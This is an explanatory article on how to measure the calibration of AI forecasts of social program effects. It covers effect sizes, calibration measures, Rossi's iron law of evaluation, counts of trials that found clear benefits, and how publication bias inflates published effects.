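# Calibrating AI forecasts of the benefits of large-scale social interventions

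## What is forecast and how calibration is measured

Calibration is the agreement between what a forecaster predicts and what happens. Social interventions are policies and programs that aim to improve people's schooling, health, earnings or behavior. A forecast of an intervention estimates how much it will change those things before anyone has the results. Researchers have long asked experts for such forecasts, and they now put the same questions to large language models. These are the AI systems behind chatbots, and they are trained on large amounts of text.

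Suppose an official asks a model how much a national tutoring program would raise students' test scores, and the model's forecast is 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody could check that forecast, because the question doesn't specify what the students would do without the program, whether absentees count, or which test to use. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models questions that a later result could settle. Each question specifies an intervention, an outcome, a group of people and a unit. One is how much the treatments in a pricing experiment would change the probability, in percentage points, that a visitor to a shop buys something.

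### Treatment effects and their units

All these questions are about a treatment effect, which is the difference between an outcome with an intervention and what it would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without tutoring, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized trial, they assign people or places to the intervention by chance, so that apart from the intervention, the groups differ only by luck.

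A large American tutoring trial gives an idea of the effect sizes involved. In the 2023–24 school year, Bhatt, Chau and colleagues randomized 17,330 students in eight school systems (*Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*, 2025). Chicago had more eligible students than places, so the places were filled by lottery. Across all sites, offering students the more expensive of two forms of tutoring raised their scores by 0.046 standard deviations.

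The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely an outcome is spread, and dividing a treatment effect by it puts results from different tests on one scale. If test scores have an SD of 100 points, an effect of 0.046 SD is 4.6 points, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Bhatt and colleagues also express the effect as learning time. They expected students like those in their study to gain 0.47 SD in a nine-month school year, so 0.046 SD is a little under one month of learning.

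Outcomes with only two values convert in the same way. When about half of people have the outcome, its SD is about 0.5, so a program that raises college enrollment from 48% to 52% has an effect of 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08 SD. Where 90% already enroll, the SD is only 0.3, and the same increase of four percentage points is 0.13 SD. The SD also depends on whom the researchers recruit. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* that a study of a narrow slice of the population has a smaller SD and hence a larger standardized effect, even if the program does as much for each person. SD units therefore allow comparisons across outcomes, but a larger effect in SDs doesn't always mean that a program achieved more.

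In the trial by Bhatt and colleagues, 86% of students offered tutoring attended at least one session, as did just under 3% of the control group, who had no offer. The effect of 0.046 SD is an average over all students offered tutoring, whether or not they attended, which evaluators call the intent-to-treat effect. If an offer has no effect on students who ignore it, the effect of taking part is the effect of the offer divided by the difference in attendance between the two groups, or 0.046 ÷ 0.83 = 0.055 SD. An AI model that correctly forecasts the effect of taking part will therefore appear about 20% too high if its forecast is scored against the effect of the offer.

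People can also count as "taking part" while barely using a program. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in schools. Almost all the students (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practiced. For a policymaker, the relevant effect is usually that of offering the program, since a government cannot make people use it.

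The comparison group matters as much as the treated group. Bhatt and colleagues surveyed staff who coordinated tutoring in the trial's schools, and over 80% reported that more than three quarters of their students could use computer-assisted learning in math or reading. The trial therefore measured what tutoring adds to that help. The same tutoring might well add more in a school that offered no other help.

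### Averages and reference classes

Almost every forecast is of an average, which depends on which people it covers. Gelman and colleagues imagine a medical treatment that saves some patients and makes no difference to the rest. If doctors can screen patients so that the treatment can save 65% of those in the trial, it raises survival by 65 percentage points. In a broader population where it can save only 20%, the same treatment raises survival by 20 points, so it has no single average effect.

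A forecaster who has no result for a specific program can start from a reference class, the set of past cases whose results serve as the starting estimate for a new one. Tutoring has many past cases, and the starting estimate depends heavily on which ones the forecaster includes. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. They then kept only trials that resembled what American policymakers had in mind, which meant larger U.S. programs with third-party standardized tests as the outcome. The average fell to 0.21 SD for programs with 400 to 999 students and to 0.16 SD for programs with 1,000 or more.

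So an AI model could answer the official's question with 0.42 SD and cite a sound review of randomized trials, yet its forecast would be more than twice the figure for large programs and nine times the effect of the offer that Bhatt and colleagues measured. There is no rule for how narrow the class should be. Past results are more relevant when the class closely matches the new program, but there are fewer of them, so their average is less reliable.

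### Four ways for a forecast to be right or wrong

A model might forecast effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 SD for three programs whose effects turn out to be 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 SD.

It ranks the programs correctly. The usual measure of ranking is the correlation between forecasts and results, which is 1 when they lie on a rising straight line, as they do here. Anyone who used the forecasts only to pick the best program would pick correctly.

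The mean bias is the average of forecast minus result. The three errors are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 SD, so the mean bias is 0.10 SD, and the forecasts are too high on average. This measure works only if all outcomes are coded in the same direction. For example, a model might forecast a gain of 0.2 SD in test scores and a change of −0.2 SD in crime, when the true figures are 0.1 and −0.1. It has doubled both effects, but its errors cancel and its mean bias is zero. If every outcome is coded so that higher is better, both errors are 0.1 SD, and so is the mean bias.

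The calibration slope is how much the actual effect rises, on average, when the forecast rises by one unit. To find it, researchers fit the line

result = a + b × forecast

and read off b. In the example b is 0.5: two programs that the model places 0.10 SD apart really differ by 0.05. A slope of 1 is the target, and below 1 the forecasts exaggerate the differences between programs. The measure comes from medical statistics, where Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, apply it to estimates of patients' risk. There a slope below 1 means risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

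The slope can mislead when used alone. Forecasts of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 SD for the same three programs have a perfect slope of 1, but each is 0.10 SD too high. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, reviewed 33 papers that tested medical prediction models and found that 17 measured calibration only by the slope.

Interval coverage tests a model's stated uncertainty by measuring how often results fall inside its forecast ranges. For example, a model may give an 80% interval alongside its single-number forecast, with a 10% chance that the result falls above the interval and a 10% chance that it falls below. Over many programs, about 80% of results should fall inside these intervals. If only half do, the model is overconfident. Counting the misses above and below separately helps show whether the forecasts are too high, in which case most misses will be below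 the interval.

A model that ranks cases well can still lead to bad decisions if its estimates are too high. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of heart disease risk that other researchers tested on two million British patients. The models separated patients who later fell ill from those who did not about equally well, but one overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the overestimating one 206. Similarly, a funder who backs every program with a forecast effect above some threshold will back too many if the forecasts are too high. Overestimates do much less harm if the funder only ranks the programs and funds them from the top until the money runs out.

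### Squared error and the zero forecast

When researchers want one number for overall accuracy, they usually use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and results. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 0.30 SD counts as much as nine misses of 0.10 SD.

A mean squared error means little without something to compare it with. Weather forecasters use a measure called skill, which *Forecast verification* defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one. For social programs, the simple reference that is hardest to dismiss is the zero forecast, which predicts no effect for every intervention. Its precedent is the sociologist Peter Rossi's 1987 "iron law of evaluation", under which the best advance estimate of a large social program's measured net impact is zero.

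The table compares four sets of forecasts for the same three programs.

| Forecasts (SD) for results of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | Correlation | Mean bias | Calibration slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0117 |
| 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 0.00, 0.10, 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0017 |
| 0, 0, 0 (zero forecast) | undefined | −0.10 | undefined | 0.0117 |

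The model that doubled every effect has the same mean squared error as the zero forecast, even though it ranks the programs perfectly. Tripling the effects would have made its error larger. Mean bias accounts for 0.10² = 0.0100 of the model's 0.0117 mean squared error. Because the model overstates every effect by the same factor, halving its forecasts would correct them. Shrinkage, a more general correction, pulls forecasts toward the average of a reference class. The zero forecast can't be corrected by rescaling because it is the same for every program.

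### Noise in the results

So far this section has treated trial results as true effects, but a trial only estimates the effect of a treatment. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a small medical study with 100 patients in each group, in which 94% of the treated patients and 90% of the others survive. The estimated effect is 0.04, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is also 0.04. The data are consistent with true effects from about −0.04 to 0.12. A forecast that matched the true effect exactly would still appear wrong if the study's estimate differed from it.

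One way around this is to simulate. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares predicted risks with the true risks of invented patients, which the simulation knows. For real programs nobody knows the true effect, but it is possible to correct the average. If chance error is unrelated to the forecast, the expected squared gap between forecast and result is the squared gap between forecast and true effect, plus the squared standard error. Subtracting that last term leaves an estimate of the part that interests us:

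adjusted squared error = (forecast − result)² − (standard error)²

With a forecast of 0.10, a result of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.04, the squared error is 0.0036, and subtracting the squared standard error of 0.0016 leaves 0.0020. The adjusted error for a single program can be negative if the result is close to the forecast, so the adjustment makes sense only as an average over many programs. When Vivalt applied it to 538 forecasts by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the mean squared error fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so nearly two fifths of the apparent error was noise in the trials.

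Among the other measures, chance error lowers the correlation but tends to average out of the mean bias and the slope, given enough trials. Intervals have to be wide enough to allow for it, so Vivalt told the models to include sampling variability in theirs. The subtraction does not correct for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null ones, because that bias pushes the published results in one direction.

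### Effects and benefits

People who ask how much good a policy would do usually want to know more than its treatment effect. The benefit also depends on how many people the policy reaches, how long the effect lasts, what it costs and what harm it does. An effect of 0.40 SD for 500 students adds up to far less learning than 0.05 SD for a million. Cost can also reverse a ranking. The trial by Bhatt and colleagues tested two forms of tutoring, at about $2,000 and $1,200 per student. The cheaper form did at least as well, so each dollar spent on it bought more than twice the gain.

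An average effect can also hide harm to some people. A drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points may save 250 patients in every 1,000 and hurt nobody. Gelman and colleagues note that it may instead save 350 and kill 100. Scores for forecasts of treatment effects leave all this out. For example, Vivalt's comparison of programs by forecast sets aside differences in cost and treats a one-standard-deviation improvement in any outcome as equally valuable.

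Errors in estimates of a program's effect, reach and duration multiply. A model that overestimates each by 25% will put the total benefit at nearly double its true value (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). Most tests of AI systems so far concern treatment effects in survey and field experiments, and a good record on those is only partial evidence that a system can forecast total benefit accurately.

The open questions are whether AI forecasts overestimate benefits, by how much, and for which interventions. The last question matters most to anyone choosing among programs. If the calibration slope is below 1, the overestimate grows with the forecast, so it is largest for the programs that look most worth funding.

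## What randomized trials of social programs have found

Whether a forecast of 0.3 SD is too high depends on what similar programs have achieved. Peter Rossi, a leading expert on program evaluation from the 1960s on, believed that most large programs had achieved nothing measurable. *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (Rossi, 1987) summed up two decades of evaluations in four "laws," each named after a metal.

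Rossi's iron law is that the expected value of any estimate of a large social program's net impact (its treatment effect) is zero. By large programs he meant those that an established agency runs across a region or a whole country, not small demonstrations or programs run by their own designers. His stainless steel law is that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely its estimate is to be zero. Rossi attributed this to selection. People who sign up for job training may be more motivated than people who don't, and many would have found work anyway, so simply comparing the two groups makes the program look effective. Random assignment removes this bias.

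Rossi's brass law is that programs designed to change individuals are especially likely to fail. His zinc law is that only programs likely to fail get evaluated. He admitted that nobody could prove the zinc law, but saw some truth in it because officials rarely evaluate a program that everyone expects to work, such as the American old-age pension.

Rossi cited reviews of several fields as evidence. Job retraining had not succeeded, most attempts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most new teaching methods did little better than the old ones. Rossi also listed exceptions. Pensions and Medicare had greatly improved the lives of older Americans, federally subsidized family planning clinics had reduced births, and patients in psychotherapy ended up a third of a standard deviation better off than people without it. Rossi called the laws "slightly overdrawn" and defended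 them only as statistical regularities.

### Rossi's explanations and second thoughts

Some critics blamed the null results on the evaluation methods. Rossi thought the results were real and looked for faults in the programs.

Some programs rest on a wrong theory of the problem. Many prison programs assumed that personality disorders cause crime, but the personalities of a whole population don't change fast enough to explain why crime rates rise and fall. Other programs start from a real problem but are poorly designed. In one American experiment, poor households could get a rent subsidy if they lived in housing that met certain standards. Few moved to qualify, because moving would have cost them most of what they gained.

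Poor delivery can ruin a program too. In the 1960s, California prisons had guards lead group counseling and asked prisoners to be frank with them. Houston police phoned about 230 crime victims over a year to offer help, but could do little except refer them to other agencies. The victims they called thought no better of the police than victims they hadn't called.

Rossi also argued that planners underestimate how complex social problems are, so they expect too much of even the best programs. Evaluators who share those expectations then run trials too small to detect the modest effects that programs do have.

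By 2003, Rossi was embarrassed by the earlier paper. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) complained that people easily misunderstood it and often misused it, and admitted that its laws came from an impression formed by reading a great many evaluations, not from data. That impression had since changed. Rossi now knew of quite a large number of well-run evaluations with substantial effects, though probably still a minority, and concluded that nobody should take the iron and stainless steel laws seriously as first stated. Rossi had no firm numbers for this revised view either, but others have since counted how many evaluations find such effects.

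### Three meanings of "expected value zero"

People use the iron law to make three claims. The literal one is that the average effect of large programs is zero. A looser and more common one is that most evaluations find no statistically significant effect, meaning that any effect they measure is small enough to be due to chance. Rossi also meant the law as advice to forecasters that zero is the best estimate before the results are in.

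One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose nine out of ten programs have no effect and the tenth has an effect of 0.50 SD. Most evaluations will find no effect, yet the average effect is 0.05 SD. The best guess for a program drawn at random from the ten depends on the scoring rule. Guessing the average, 0.05 SD, gives the smallest expected squared error, while guessing the median, zero, gives the smallest expected absolute error.

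### How many programs succeed

*Federal Programs for Youth* (Baron and Sawhill, 2010) is the tally closest to Rossi's subject because it covers entire federal programs. It found ten cases since 1990 in which evaluators had randomly assigned people to a whole program or a control group. Nine of the programs had weak or no positive effects, including Head Start, a $7 billion preschool program, and Job Corps, which spent $1.5 billion on job training for disadvantaged young people. The exception was Early Head Start, a program for infants and toddlers, which produced modest gains.

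Straight Talk on Evidence, a website where a team at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation reviews evaluations, later extended the count to 13 programs. By then the Early Head Start children had reached age ten, and the early gains that had made their program an exception were gone. Eleven of the 13 programs had either no significant effects on their main outcomes or small ones that soon faded. An adult job training program raised earnings modestly, by 5% to 10%. The clear success was National Guard Youth ChalleNGe, a residential program for teenagers who have dropped out of high school. After three years, it had raised their annual earnings by 20%, or about $2,600.

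The Teacher Incentive Fund, one of the eleven disappointments, gave school districts $1.8 billion between 2006 and 2012 to set up performance bonuses for teachers and principals in high-need schools. Evaluators randomized 138 schools in ten districts and followed them for four years. At the end, students in the bonus schools scored about 0.04 SD higher in reading and math, a gain of one or two percentile points. The program counts as a failure in the tally because this gain was not statistically significant, although the estimate is close to the 0.046 SD that Bhatt and colleagues measured for tutoring.

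The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, has commissioned many trials of narrower interventions such as curricula, software and teacher training. *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, 2013) counted 90 interventions, of which 11 (12%) had positive effects. The Coalition counted only students' achievement when a trial also measured teachers' knowledge, and it gave the longest follow-up precedence over earlier ones. Two effects of 0.05 and 0.06 SD were statistically significant, but the Coalition classed them as "weak or no positive effects" because they were small.

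Job training has done somewhat better. About 75% of the programs tested in US Department of Labor trials with results reported between 1992 and 2013 had weak or no effects, according to Straight Talk on Evidence. Business experiments have a similar failure rate. Of 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft, 80% to 90% reportedly showed no significant effect.

*Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) draws on David Farrington and Brandon Welsh's survey of 122 randomized criminal justice trials over fifty years. The survey included every trial reported in English that had at least 100 participants and measured offending. The programs ranged from therapy and job training to boot camps. Only 29 trials (24%) found a statistically significant improvement, and 77 (63%) had an estimate in the desired direction.

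Stevenson concludes that limited programs seldom change the course of people's lives. A job program may help for a while, but the conditions that kept someone out of work are still there when it ends. The policy magazine Vital City published two replies. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* accepts the core claim and extends it to other fields. *The Case for Optimism* accepts part of it but defends randomized trials, arguing that they have made a big difference to policy.

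The largest collection of evaluations from poorer countries is by Eva Vivalt, who later ran the test of AI forecasts described above. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) used results from 635 evaluations of 20 types of development program, such as cash transfers. According to her slides, 474 of these were randomized trials. In an early draft, quoted by readers in an online discussion with the same title, 37% of results were positive and significant, 58% were insignificant, and 5% were negative and significant.

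In each of these tallies, most results fall short of a clear success. But the success rates are hard to compare, because the bar for success was an effect of useful size in some tallies and any statistically significant effect in others.

### How large the effects are

A count of significant results doesn't show whether the remaining programs had no effect or a small one. Distinguishing the two requires effect sizes from a set of trials that includes the failures. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) used 141 trials with 1.2 million students from two funders that require publication of every result, which prevents publication bias. The funders are the Education Endowment Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Education Evaluation. The latter is part of the Institute of Education Sciences, so some of its trials are also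 in the Coalition's count.

The average effect was 0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.08. The average is above zero, so the literal version of the iron law is false for these trials, but the effect is small. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* expresses it as a 51.7% chance that a random student from the treated group outscores a random student from the control group.

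The median was lower, at 0.03 SD, because a few large effects pulled up the average. Estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.74 SD. The British trials were more skewed, with a median of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.74, compared with 0.05 and 0.40 for the American trials. The extreme results came mostly from smaller trials, and when Lortie-Forgues and Inglis gave more weight to the precise trials, the average fell to 0.04 SD.

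A forecaster also needs to know how much effects vary. A rough figure follows from the confidence interval, which extends 0.02 SD on either side of the average:

spread of the estimates ≈ (0.02 ÷ 1.96) × √141 ≈ 0.12 SD

Part of this spread is chance error. The trials' own confidence intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.08. Removing it leaves the spread of the true effects:

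spread of the true effects ≈ √(0.12² − 0.08²) ≈ 0.09 SD

Both figures are approximate because the published interval is rounded. Even so, the spread of effects across programs appears to be larger than the average effect. If true effects followed a bell curve with this average and spread, a quarter of programs would do some harm, and one in ten would have an effect above about 0.18 SD. The maximum of 0.74 suggests a longer upper tail than a bell curve has, although the largest estimates are also the most likely to be partly due to chance.

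These figures can be used to test zero as a first guess. If a forecaster gives every program the same number, the mean squared error is the squared spread of the estimates plus the squared distance between that number and the average result. A forecast of zero has an error of 0.12² + 0.06² = 0.018. A forecast of 0.06 SD has an error of 0.12² = 0.014, about a fifth lower. Zero is therefore not the best guess, but it is hard to do much better without knowing something about the individual program. Zero also has a lower error than any single number above 0.12 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis mention a well-known synthesis of more than 800 education meta-analyses, with an average effect of 0.40 SD. Using that figure as the forecast for all 141 trials would have produced about seven times the error of forecasting zero.

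Other collections of education trials have somewhat higher averages. Evans and Yuan's *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* covers 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries. In the randomized trials, the median effect was 0.10 SD on learning and 0.07 SD on access to school (enrollment or attendance). The 90th percentile for access was 0.30 SD across 74 trials.

The choice of test affects these figures. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues cite a median effect of 0.17 SD on narrow tests, which often closely match what the program teaches, and 0.10 SD on broad ones. A forecast for a national exam should therefore start lower than one for a test that the program's developers wrote.

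In the table's first three rows, a "clear benefit" excludes effects that the reviewers judged too weak. In the other rows, it means any statistically significant effect in the right direction.

| Programs | Number | Clear benefit | Average effect | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire US federal programs | 13 | 2 (15%) | – | 20% higher earnings |
| Institute of Education Sciences trials | 90 | 11 (12%) | – | – |
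| US Department of Labor trials | – | about 25% | – | – |
| Large British and US education trials | 141 | 32 (23%) | mean 0.06 SD, median 0.03 SD | maximum 0.74 SD |
| Criminal justice trials | 122 | 29 (24%) | – | – |
| Development programs (early draft) | – | 37% | – | – |
| School access in poorer countries | 74 | – | median 0.07 SD | 90th percentile 0.30 SD |

### Small effects and small trials

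Most of these trials could not reliably detect an effect of average size. Statistical power is the chance that a trial gives a significant result if the program has an effect of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated the power of each of their 141 trials to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. Average power was 23%, and only nine trials reached 80%. The typical trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or more.

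Of the trials of the 141 programs, 23% gave a significant positive result. About the same share would have done so if every program had raised achievement by exactly 0.06 SD, compared with only about 2.5% if none had worked. The programs' effects varied by more than chance would explain, but a 77% "failure rate" is what one would expect if all of them worked slightly, so it is no evidence that most do nothing.

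To separate evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also compared how well each trial's result fit the hypothesis that the program had no effect and the hypothesis that it had a positive effect, most likely a small one and rarely above 0.4 SD. The data favored no effect in 38% of trials and a positive effect in 23%. The other 40% were inconclusive.

Stevenson answers the objection about power by assuming that the criminal justice trials had only a 40% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter to policymakers. If all the programs had effects at least that large, at least 40% of the trials should have been significant, but only 24% were. If the 40% assumption is right, this shows that not all the programs had useful effects. But if 60% of them did, about 24% of the trials would still have been significant (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), and the other programs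 could have had small effects. Small average benefits are more likely than none, because 63% of estimates were in the desired direction, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the programs had no effect.

Sims and colleagues extended the series of British trials to 2025 and found that confidence intervals had not narrowed appreciably. Larger samples would help, but they are expensive, because even a simple comparison of two groups needs nearly 20,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 SD. This imprecision limits what forecasters can learn from any single trial. Sims and colleagues estimate that a trial with a middling result is statistically indistinguishable from trials anywhere between the 10th and the 70th percentile.

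### Do better designs bring effects down to zero?

The tallies can also be used to check the stainless steel law. The Coalition judged that the trials of 77 of its 90 interventions had no major limitations, and seven of those interventions (9%) had positive effects. Of the 13 with weaker trials, four (31%) had positive effects, though these numbers are small. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite a review in which education experiments found average effects of 0.16 SD with random assignment and 0.23 SD without it. Stevenson reports a similar gap for hot spots policing, which sends extra patrols to the places with the most crime. The effects were 0.11 in the randomized trials and 0.17 in the other studies.

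Evans and Yuan, however, found similar effects in randomized and non-randomized studies from poorer countries. Rossi was right that weak designs often make a program look better than it is, but better designs did not reduce the average effect to zero in any of these comparisons.

### How far one result predicts the next

Vivalt's 2020 paper tests how well the results of one trial predict those of another trial of the same kind of program. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, a forecaster who used one study to predict whether a similar study would find a positive or a negative effect would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A prediction of the size of the effect would typically be wrong by about 249%. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*, report a lower figure,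 that a typical result differs from the average of similar studies by almost 100%.

Vivalt found that details of a study explain an appreciable part of this variation. Government-run programs, for example, have smaller effects than those run by researchers or charities, even in samples of the same size. A good forecaster, human or AI, can therefore improve on the average of a reference class by considering who will run the program and where.

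### Similar services in the control group

A program appears less effective when members of the control group get similar help elsewhere, as in the tutoring trial. The best-known case is the national trial of Head Start, in which, according to Stevenson, about a third of the children in the control group attended other preschools. Suppose that any preschool raises test scores by 0.20 SD, that every child offered Head Start attends, and that a third of the control group attends another preschool. The difference between the groups is then only 0.20 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.13 SD.

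That figure is right for a government adding Head Start places where other preschools exist, but too low for one opening preschools where there are none. The health policy evaluator Randall Brown notes in the *2020 Rossi Award Lecture* that the United States now has so many overlapping programs that evaluators struggle to find comparison areas without them. If such programs keep spreading, the measured effect of adding one more should fall, even if each program works as well as before.

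### Effects that appear late and effects that fade

Some benefits take years to appear. In Moving to Opportunity, a randomized trial in several American cities, families in high-poverty neighborhoods received housing vouchers, some of which they could use only in low-poverty areas. According to Stevenson's summary of the long-run results, children who moved before age 13 later earned more and were more likely to attend college, while the effects on those who moved as teenagers were, if anything, slightly negative. A trial that ended before the younger children grew up would have missed their higher earnings, which were the main benefit. The long-term data still showed no significant effect on arrests for violent crime.

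A program that succeeds at first can also fail at longer follow-up. Job Corps raised earnings for several years, but the gains then disappeared, as did the early benefits of Early Head Start. The Coalition's rule of counting the latest result disadvantages programs whose effects fade, which is appropriate if the aim is lasting change. A forecast should specify the date of the outcome, because a program may have a real effect after one year and none after five, or the reverse.

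### Successful sites behind a poor average

Most large federal programs fund local organizations that spend the money in different ways. Head Start centers, for instance, differ in their curriculum, hours and staff. Straight Talk on Evidence argues that some centers are probably effective, but that ineffective or even harmful ones lower the average effect nationally. Charter schools are a stronger example, because researchers have tested one group of them separately. On average, charter schools do not raise achievement compared with ordinary public schools nearby, but the KIPP charter network has done much better than its local counterparts in high-quality randomized trials.

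Someone who forecasts the effect of the whole program still needs the average across all sites, including the bad ones. Picking out good sites after the fact is also risky, because some will look good by luck. If 20 sites have no effect and each site's estimate has a standard error of 0.15 SD, the highest estimate will average about 0.28 SD. The evidence for KIPP is convincing because it comes from trials of KIPP itself.

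### Programs that worked

Some of the most persuasive successes are in sectoral job training, which prepares people for jobs in a specific industry that is hiring locally. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that a randomized trial of one such program, Project QUEST, showed sizable earnings gains for low-income workers after nine years. It also reports that another, Per Scholas, produced major earnings gains that researchers reproduced in a further trial. Retraining was one of the failures on Rossi's list, so a forecaster who applied the general record to these programs would have been too pessimistic.

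Career Academies, which operate inside low-income high schools, raised earnings by an average of $2,200 a year over the long term, according to Baron and Sawhill. Baron (2013) told a congressional subcommittee that some welfare-to-work programs of the 1980s and 1990s produced sizable increases in employment and earnings and reduced the use of government assistance. Baron and Sawhill also cite Carrera, a pregnancy prevention program that cut pregnancies and births among teenage girls by 40% to 50%.

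Summer jobs for teenagers have reduced their involvement in crime in several cities. Stevenson counts them among the few interventions with repeated success, citing a 43% fall in violence over sixteen months in Chicago and a 35% fall in violent crime in Boston. But the programs did not raise participants' later wages or improve their schooling, so a forecast that they would also transform young people's prospects would have been badly wrong.

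Early successes don't always replicate. Rossi's list of exceptions included an experiment in Minneapolis in which arrests reduced repeat domestic violence, but only one of six later trials found a significant benefit.

The tallies may not represent social programs as a whole, because the evaluated programs are not a random sample. If Rossi's zinc law is partly right, the tallies leave out policies whose benefits are too obvious to test. But the education funders chose interventions that looked promising, so ordinary school programs may do worse than the 0.06 SD average.

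### What evaluators make of the law now

Evaluators still defend a weaker version of the iron law. In *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2023) calls the original somewhat overstated but argues that failures far outnumber successes and that benefits are rarely large. In *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, Besharov (2024) reads Rossi's laws as humorous exaggeration with a serious purpose. On this reading, Rossi worried mainly that evaluations did not add up to general knowledge about social problems that designers could use to build better programs.

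Brown also expresses the iron law as a Bayesian prior, an estimate of the likely effects that is made before the data come in and then combined with them. Brown suggests a prior with an average of zero and a spread based on what is known about true effects. This prior pulls an implausibly large result from a new trial toward zero, but a program with strong evidence can still receive a high estimate. Brown warns against treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of failure, since a small trial may miss a worthwhile effect. The iron law is most useful to a forecaster in this form, as a starting point that evidence can overturn. The education trials suggest that an average slightly above zero would be a somewhat better starting point.

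The economist Jeffrey Liebman's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, published in Vital City, argues that even the most admired programs often fail. Liebman cites the Camden Coalition, which gave intensive support to patients with very high health care use, and the South Carolina expansion of Nurse Family Partnership, which is near the top of most lists of proven programs. Both were delivered carefully, but evaluators found little or no effect in either case. A program's good reputation is therefore weak grounds for a high forecast of its benefits. Liebman suggests that the search for effective programs may still be worth its cost, even if it takes 50 attempts to find one that works and can grow.

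Liebman also proposes that trials include a third group that receives the cost of the program in cash. A program would then have to do more good than the money, which is a harder test than doing better than nothing. Zero can also be a foolish first guess for the effect of cash. Rossi points out that when researchers tested income guarantees in the 1970s, nobody doubted that the payments would raise poor people's incomes. The open questions were whether recipients would work less and divorce more.

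## Why published effects shrink on replication

When another team repeats a published study, the effect usually shrinks. One reason is that most research has no rule requiring every result to be published, and the resulting publication bias makes the effects in print larger on average than all the effects researchers measure. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis pooled 141 education trials whose funders do publish every result, and found an average effect of 0.06 SD. Language models learn from the published literature, so the size of the inflation matters for their forecasts.

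### Selection among honest studies

Suppose many teams each test a program with a true effect of 0.06 SD. Every team runs an unbiased trial with a standard error of 0.05 SD, and journals publish only significant positive results.

To be significant at the usual 5% level, a positive estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here is 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098 SD. The true effect is below that bar. A trial can clear it only if luck raises the estimate by at least 0.038 SD, or 0.76 standard errors, and about 22% of trials are that lucky. The average of their estimates follows from the shape of the bell curve:

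average published effect = 0.06 + 0.05 × (0.299 ÷ 0.224) ≈ 0.127 SD

Here 0.299 is the height of the standard bell curve at 0.76, and 0.224 is the share of the area under the curve beyond that point. The average published effect is twice the true effect, even though every trial was sound. Pooling more published trials doesn't correct this, because they all passed the same threshold to be published.

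If a second team repeats one of these trials with new participants, the luck doesn't carry over, so the new estimate will average 0.06 SD, less than half the published figure. If the team makes its trial large enough to have 80% power for an effect of 0.127 SD, it will have only about 26% power for the true effect. Roughly three out of four replications will therefore fail to reach statistical significance, even though every program works.

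Small samples make the inflation worse. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the standard error is about 2 ÷ √(number of participants), in SD units. In the table, the true effect stays at 0.06 SD and only the size of the trials changes.

| Participants | Standard error (SD) | Share of trials published | Average published effect (SD) | Published ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.24 | 4.0 |
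| 1,600 | 0.05 | 22% | 0.127 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 85% | 0.065 | 1.1 |

Inflated estimates also lead researchers to plan trials that are too small. Gelman and colleagues describe a team whose pilot study suggests that a treatment raises survival by four percentage points, when the true figure is one. The main study would need 16 times as many patients as the team calculates. If the undersized study still gives a significant result, its estimate of the effect will be far too high, and the next team may use that estimate to plan its own trial.

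Flexible analysis also inflates published effects, because researchers can often choose which outcomes, subgroups and statistical models to report. Suppose each trial measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a true effect of 0.06 SD and a standard error of 0.05 SD. The chance of finding at least one significant effect is 72%, compared with 22% for a single outcome. If every team reports only its largest estimate, the average reported effect is 0.118 SD, even if journals publish everything. Real outcomes are usually correlated, so the inflation would be smaller.

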